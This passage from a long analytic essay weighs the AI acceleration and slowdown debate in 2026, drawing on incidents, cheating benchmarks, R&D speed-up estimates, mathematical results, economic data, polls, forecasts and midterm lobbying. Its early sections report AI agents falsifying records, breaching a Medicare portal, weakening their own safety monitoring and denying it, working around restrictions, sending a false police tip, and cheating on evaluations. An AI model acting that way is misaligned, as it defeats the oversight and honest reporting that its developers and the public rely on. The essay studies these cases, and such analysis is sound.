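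This is close to what Wiener feared in 1960, when he imagined a machine that wins on points while sacrificing what its makers care about. It also supports Yudkowsky's argument that power is useful for almost any goal, since the goal here was only to pass a test. The incident gives less support to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, because the agents wanted access for a narrow purpose and left records people could later read. It was also the kind of clear warning that Amodei had hoped dangerous AI would give before a catastrophe. A decelerationist can answer that more capable agents might falsify far more than 7% of their records.

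METR's account has gaps. OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to about two and a half weeks, and METR spent most of that time on the last seven days. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said the text explains any important removal. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI to read most of it, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that this AI was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

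### Other incidents

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

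Four days later OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quoted the company's suggestion that the behavior might be "benign" persistence, but OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation. These cases matter more than the small damage they caused suggests, because most plans for using powerful AI safely rely on monitoring it.

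Anthropic's first disclosures came from a July review of more than 141,000 of its tests, which found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, so they attacked real targets without having to break out. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reported that a much larger search found four incidents in total, all in tests built by the same outside partner. People are mostly to blame for these incidents, and Andreessen could fairly cite them as ordinary engineering failures.

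That defence doesn't cover Anthropic's report of 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described actions that Claude, Anthropic's model, had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Another Fortune article, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), reported that a small Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a human, according to Anthropic's *Improving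 our alignment and security efforts*.

The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Such counts are weak evidence of which company is the most dangerous, because reporting is voluntary. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that doesn't search at all.

### How often models cheat

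Controlled tests avoid this problem because every model faces the same situations. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published data on how often models exploited loopholes to score well without completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

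The wide range in cheating rates supports the view that developers can train this behaviour away. It also partly supports Zuckerberg's view that companies have reasons to make AI obedient, since some clearly try. But one developer still released a model that cheats in more than half of such runs. The two companies with the best scores also disclosed the most serious incidents, though these mostly involved earlier or unreleased models, and the companies may have looked harder for problems.

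Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its percentages still don't show how often a model cheats in ordinary use, because researchers choose scenarios where cheating is possible. Models may also recognise that someone is testing them, which would make a low score less reassuring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of tests as they improve.

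*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, where it can make a model look more skilled than it is. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of cases.

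### From incidents to the risk of extinction

These incidents can't be turned into a probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows what fraction of serious AI incidents would lead to one. Aircraft safety engineers have decades of records showing roughly how many near misses occur for each crash, so when near misses rise, they can estimate how much the danger has grown. The events of 2026 would be terrifying if one serious AI incident in a thousand led to a global catastrophe and only a nuisance if one in a billion did, and they are consistent with either ratio.

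The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. If the risk since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had been 10% a year, the chance of getting through four years safely would still have been 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Four safe years therefore barely distinguish a 10% annual risk from no risk. Past safety is also weak evidence about more capable systems, which decelerationists fear most.

The incidents provide evidence about some steps in the argument. Models sometimes pursue goals nobody authorized, isolation can fail, and developers may take months to notice. Anyone who doubted any of these should now be more worried, and several company leaders became more willing to slow down. The incidents provide much less evidence about whether an AI could defeat humanity, or whether developers will fix these faults before it can.

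### How fast AI is improving AI

Both camps expect AI to help build better AI. In a 2025 trial, however, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. By February 2026, programmers expected so much help from AI that the trial was missing the tasks where AI would help most. METR (2026) therefore warned that its newer estimate of the benefit was probably too low.

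Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

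Public evidence of faster AI progress comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Some acceleration is likely, but a doubling is less certain than the headlines suggested.

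METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. The investigators guess that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone. Anthropic staff using its best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, and the 2025 trial supports that caution.

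Even if the staff were right about their own tasks, the company might only have doubled its pace. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, so progress is about twice as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the unassisted work would limit the company to 2.2 times its earlier pace.

A doubling is more than some well-informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalls this forecast and argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

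Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

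METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more awkward for people who want to set rules in advance and tighten them when danger appears. METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It also says the company's public report understated the acceleration. This supports Scher and colleagues' warning that governments may notice a threshold only after developers have crossed it.

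### OpenAI's prediction scores

OpenAI published another measure of speed in November 2026. Before a company trains a model for particular tasks, it trains the model to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. This seemingly modest improvement came with very different abilities.

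METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Nobody has a formula for converting loss into useful abilities, and loss misses most of what models gain from later training, so this does not mean that the models' capabilities are improving seven times faster. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 despite having nearly the same loss. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement.

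The loss curve is also weaker evidence that AI is improving itself than METR's Anthropic study is. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. He expects AI to help with alignment too, but probably not fast enough for companies to safely use all the possible acceleration in pretraining. Pachocki, the chief scientist of a leading AI company, thus expects the gap between capability and safety that decelerationists describe.

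### Doubts about the acceleration

Other measurements are less dramatic. Earlier in 2026, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had competed since 2024. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress, with gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People had spent about $2,500 for each 1%. The models started from a version that the volunteers had already improved 33-fold, so the easy gains had already been made. Newer models may do better.

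*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messy. Naam found that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could finish with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular extrapolations implied. This fits the skeptics' view better than the accelerationists' or the decelerationists'. It doesn't contradict METR's main estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks, but both camps often generalise from such tasks to all intellectual work without showing that progress carries over. Progress is also becoming harder to track. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to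 measure".

The largest uncertainty is whether the acceleration will continue, because one year of data isn't enough to distinguish a single jump from the start of a runaway process. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate. If its pace doubles again each year, from two to four to eight times the old rate, those years will bring 14. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study.

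### Mathematics and medicine

The accelerationists' best evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

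This was one of many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, lists 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI did more than find easy counterexamples to conjectures. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

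OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The company posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. It later withdrew three preprints because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A 9% success rate on problems that had defeated specialists is still remarkable, and it refutes the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. Decelerationists have less reason to be surprised, because they, like accelerationists, expect AI to become extremely capable.

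Medicine has moved more slowly. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026, it gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company seeks approval. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The trial supports Andreessen's hope that AI will find useful treatments, but it has only begun, and many drugs fail at this stage. It also shows how testing can limit the benefits of faster discovery.

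### The economic record

The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. At ordinary growth of 2% a year, the economy gains that much in about two months. The effect is small partly because companies spend most of the money on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. These figures cover the gains from building AI. The gains from using it matter more to Andreessen's argument, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

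Software should show the benefits early, since programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously bad. But the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

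The record so far will disappoint anyone who expected AI to have made people much richer by now, and it best fits what skeptics predicted. It also weakens the claim that a short delay would already deprive the public of large benefits, though that loss could grow quickly if AI starts to deliver new medicines.

The mathematical results can't fill this gap in the evidence, because a rate of economic growth can't be inferred from proved theorems. If an industry that makes up 1% of the economy doubles its output and nothing else changes, GDP rises by 1%, once, and mathematical research makes up far less than 1%. A theorem could eventually transform other industries, as number theory did when it became the basis of much of modern cryptography, but that took centuries. Mathematics is also unusually suited to AI because a computer can check a finished proof in minutes at little cost, which isn't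 possible for a new drug, a school reform or a power station.

The weak economic record doesn't rule out rapid growth later. Factories had electric motors for decades, but productivity rose sharply only after owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. AI might follow the same path more quickly, since it can help with the redesign. The change would probably appear first in software, where releases and downloads would begin to rise as fast as the volume of code.

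## Surveys, forecasts and structured debates

Pollsters have asked Americans about the speed of AI development since at least 2023, and most people have favoured caution every time. The apparent size of that majority depends on the question.

### How wording changes support for a slowdown

Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covered that year's Axios Harris poll, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered a poll conducted that October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

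| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Slow AI down: 72% | Speed it up: 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower: 77% | Advance rapidly, despite errors: 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast: 64% | About right: 27%; too slow: 8% |

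The answer options probably explain most of the apparent fall in support for caution. AP-NORC let people say the pace was about right, and 27% did. Among those who picked a direction, 89% said "too fast", almost the same as the 90% who preferred slowing down in 2023. The Axios Harris and Fox polls offered only two choices, so people content with the present pace had to choose caution or haste. Few people favour errors, so 77% is a poor estimate of support for an actual pause.

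The age pattern also differs between polls. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred the measured approach, compared with 74% of Generation Z. In the Fox and AP-NORC polls, people under 30 were more cautious than older people. Bostrom's argument that older people have more reason to hurry fits those two polls but not the Axios Harris poll.

Only about two in ten of Fox's respondents chose rapid development as a way to stay ahead of China. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a September poll of 2,051 adults, reported that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. They also wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it. These views are consistent if China slows down too. The same person could look like an accelerationist or a decelerationist if a pollster asked only one of these questions, depending on which one.

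Wanting a slowdown also does not imply a fear of extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. A third is a remarkable share, but about twice as many saw a high risk to jobs.

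Americans also want things from AI that a slowdown might postpone. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their three biggest hopes for AI, according to The Decoder. Polls would probably find less support for slowing AI if they mentioned that it might delay cures, and more if they mentioned extinction.

### What AI researchers want

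AI researchers are much more divided than the public about how fast AI should progress. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those it reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers when asked how fast AI would have to progress worldwide over the following five years for them to feel most hopeful about humanity.

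| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not let a rival get ahead. They still split almost evenly, with 35% preferring slower progress and 38% faster. Yet 70% of those who answered another question wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Some researchers must therefore want both faster progress and more safety work, which neither camp's label describes.

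The same survey produced the often-quoted figure that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That was the median answer when the question mentioned "future AI advances", but the median was 10% when the question was about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed nearly a million-fold depending on how researchers asked. These figures show that many experts take the danger seriously, but they are too unstable to use as precise inputs for the formal models.

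They are also old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* listed those results as "coming soon".

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses, which formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they preferred to wait.

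These clusters resemble the two camps, but many respondents don't fit neatly into either. In the full sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least one in five agreed with both. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

Field suggests that some skeptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Yudkowsky's argument that power is useful for almost any goal, and those who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about alignment.

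Field's experiment also counts against his explanation. He had respondents read one of four passages, including an extract from Joy's essay and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives no sign that exposure to the arguments would turn skeptics into decelerationists.

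In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviews can't show how common each view is, because they covered only 25 people, chosen for their prominence.

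### The gap between insiders and everyone else

In August 2026, Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. It polled 1,334 employees, and the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same question in September, the public's figure rose to 44%.

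The groups agreed much more closely about what AI can already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought AI could already design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected it to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of Americans. The groups therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve. If the staff were more optimistic mainly because they had seen secret models, the two groups should also have disagreed about what AI can do today.

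Anthropic's staff may be right, but they are not neutral. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the company's value depends on others expecting it too. Experience with AI also seems to affect expectations. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, twice the share among people who had never tried it.

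People who expect a lot from AI aren't necessarily optimistic about its effects. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作* gives the median forecast for economic growth in 2030 as 17.1% among Anthropic's staff and 5.4% among the public. Yet most of the staff also expected American unemployment to pass 12%, almost three times its current rate. Andreessen also predicts a boom, but he considers the belief that AI will cause such job losses a fallacy.

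Independent forecasters expect slower change than Anthropic's staff. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

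Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The unconditional forecast is therefore roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be some time after it arrived.

The panel's forecasts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Superforecasters have noticed the trend, and over nine months they raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the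 United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

### Eight weeks of argument

Surveys record what people think before anyone challenges them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger. The concerned participants were AI experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were AI experts.

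For eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly converged:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
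|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said that even these small changes did not come from the arguments they had heard. This kind of stubbornness is fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields about their adversarial collaborations, and only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted. Another 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

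A commenter on the institute's post argued, in the skeptics' favour, that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if this one couldn't persuade people selected for good predictions, it probably isn't good enough. Superforecasters also had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas many concerned participants had built careers on the danger. This is a fair point, but the superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years and often have precedents. That skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and forecasters' recent underestimates of AI's abilities suggest some caution.

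People who haven't taken a side are easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares presented his and Yudkowsky's book and Kestin put objections to him. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and heard mainly one side, so the figures are weak evidence about the public. They suggest, however, that a newcomer's opinion may depend on which camp they hear from first.

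### The cruxes, then and now

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind, and they looked for ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point.

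The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose investigators find evidence that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Under Bayes' rule, a skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% should raise it to about 1.2%, while someone who starts at 20% should move to about 71%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To bring the skeptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe.

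The attack on Hugging Face bears directly on this crux about self-copying and shutdown, but doesn't clearly settle it, because OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test rather than to survive. The skeptics had told the institute that they distrusted theoretical arguments and would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. By that standard, they should now be more worried than in 2023, though their forecasts should still be far below 20%.

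The concerned group cared more about alignment research. Recent evidence on alignment is mixed, because some models now rarely cheat in tests but may detect when they are being tested. The groups' cruxes hardly overlapped, so work that would resolve one group's doubts might not change the other group's views.

Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be weak cruxes for both groups, even though they dominate arguments on social media. Neither the impressive mathematical proofs of 2026 nor the disappointing productivity figures give skeptics or worriers much evidence about whether AI will kill people.

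A newer candidate has since become prominent. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey that asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what would happen if AI sped up AI research. They ran it because people who accepted the same measurements still disagreed about what they implied. METR later found that Anthropic is probably improving its models twice as fast, which has narrowed the dispute over whether acceleration is happening, but not the dispute over what it will lead to.

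### Common ground between two forecasts

Writers with opposite visions of the future ran into the same difficulty in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. At a two-day workshop, members of both teams looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

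That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that alignment was unsolved, and that nobody should let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that using AI throughout the economy was generally good, and that a secret, rapid leap in capabilities would be dangerous. They wanted independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government.

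Their remaining disagreement is about "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Both sides accept that the world would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Kapoor and Narayanan think no laboratory can produce it by scaling up models, because such an AI would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it could learn. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

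Everyone in the group expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast already looks too slow, because within a year of the statement OpenAI's models had proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991, though someone could object that mathematics isn't an experimental science. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and have since moved them earlier.

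### Agreement about speed, disagreement about doom

Agreement about timing would not necessarily bring the camps to agree about danger, though the joint statement might suggest it would. In a later debate, Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates and fears extinction, interviewed Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker with a large following on X. Prakash expects recursive self-improvement within a year and thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human. Yet Shapira reports that Prakash puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero".

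Prakash argues that AI is a "multiplayer game" in which no single AI can take control of the future, because many companies and systems compete, somebody has to pay for every data centre, and the physical world moves slowly. He compares the doomers' scenario to a perpetual motion machine. The point about data centres is a good objection to stories in which an AI conquers the world overnight, but a weaker one to a gradual loss of control to many AIs at once. Competition between companies does not stop their systems from cooperating, and OpenAI was paying to run the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

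Prakash's zero is also less firm than it sounds, since his first answer to Shapira was 0% "on the low end, maybe 5% on the high end". He also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one. Many people would call that doom, but Prakash evidently doesn't, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe rather than how likely one is.

He had "e/acc" in his profile but removed it within a year, after reading Land and others. He told Shapira that he had wanted AI to come faster and had thought that was all e/acc stood for, but he found the movement's interest in replacing humanity "icky". He still wants AI to develop faster.

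### Facts, values or trust

The most careful evidence suggests that well-informed people disagree mainly about factual questions concerning the distant future. Both groups in the institute's study thought AI would probably surpass humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median estimates of 88% and 90%. They differed over how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything, how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the skeptics in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar odds of some very bad outcome from AI, 40% and 30%.

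When nobody can check a claim for decades, people rely on their general picture of how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Both are reasonable precedents, and no experiment before 2030 is likely to show which one fits AI.

Trust explains much of the remaining disagreement. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so participants were treating the judgment of people they respected as evidence. Trust probably matters even more to the public, who can't inspect the models. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and CBS News found similar doubts in 2026. But Fox's respondents did not agree on who would oversee AI best. About a quarter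 chose the tech industry, a quarter state governments and a quarter Congress, while 11% chose the president. Someone who trusts none of them has a reason to want AI to slow down, even with no view on superintelligence.

Differences in values are harder to measure, because few of these surveys asked how much future generations count or whether a world of digital successors would be a loss. Prakash's answer about silicon bodies suggests that people who agree about the technology can still differ in values. These differences matter most once someone has settled on a level of risk. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% can still want AI to advance at different speeds if one is thinking of a dying parent and the other of her grandchildren.

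## Elections, lobbying and unusual alliances

Accelerationists and their opponents also try to sway elections. Before the American midterms of November 2026, two rival networks spent more than $110 million to influence who would write the rules for AI. They worked mostly through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support.

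Leading the Future began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It wants one light federal standard for AI instead of separate state laws. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, describes a strategy, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, of raising a huge sum, punishing hostile candidates and funding allies in both parties.

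The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, gives the results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
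|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

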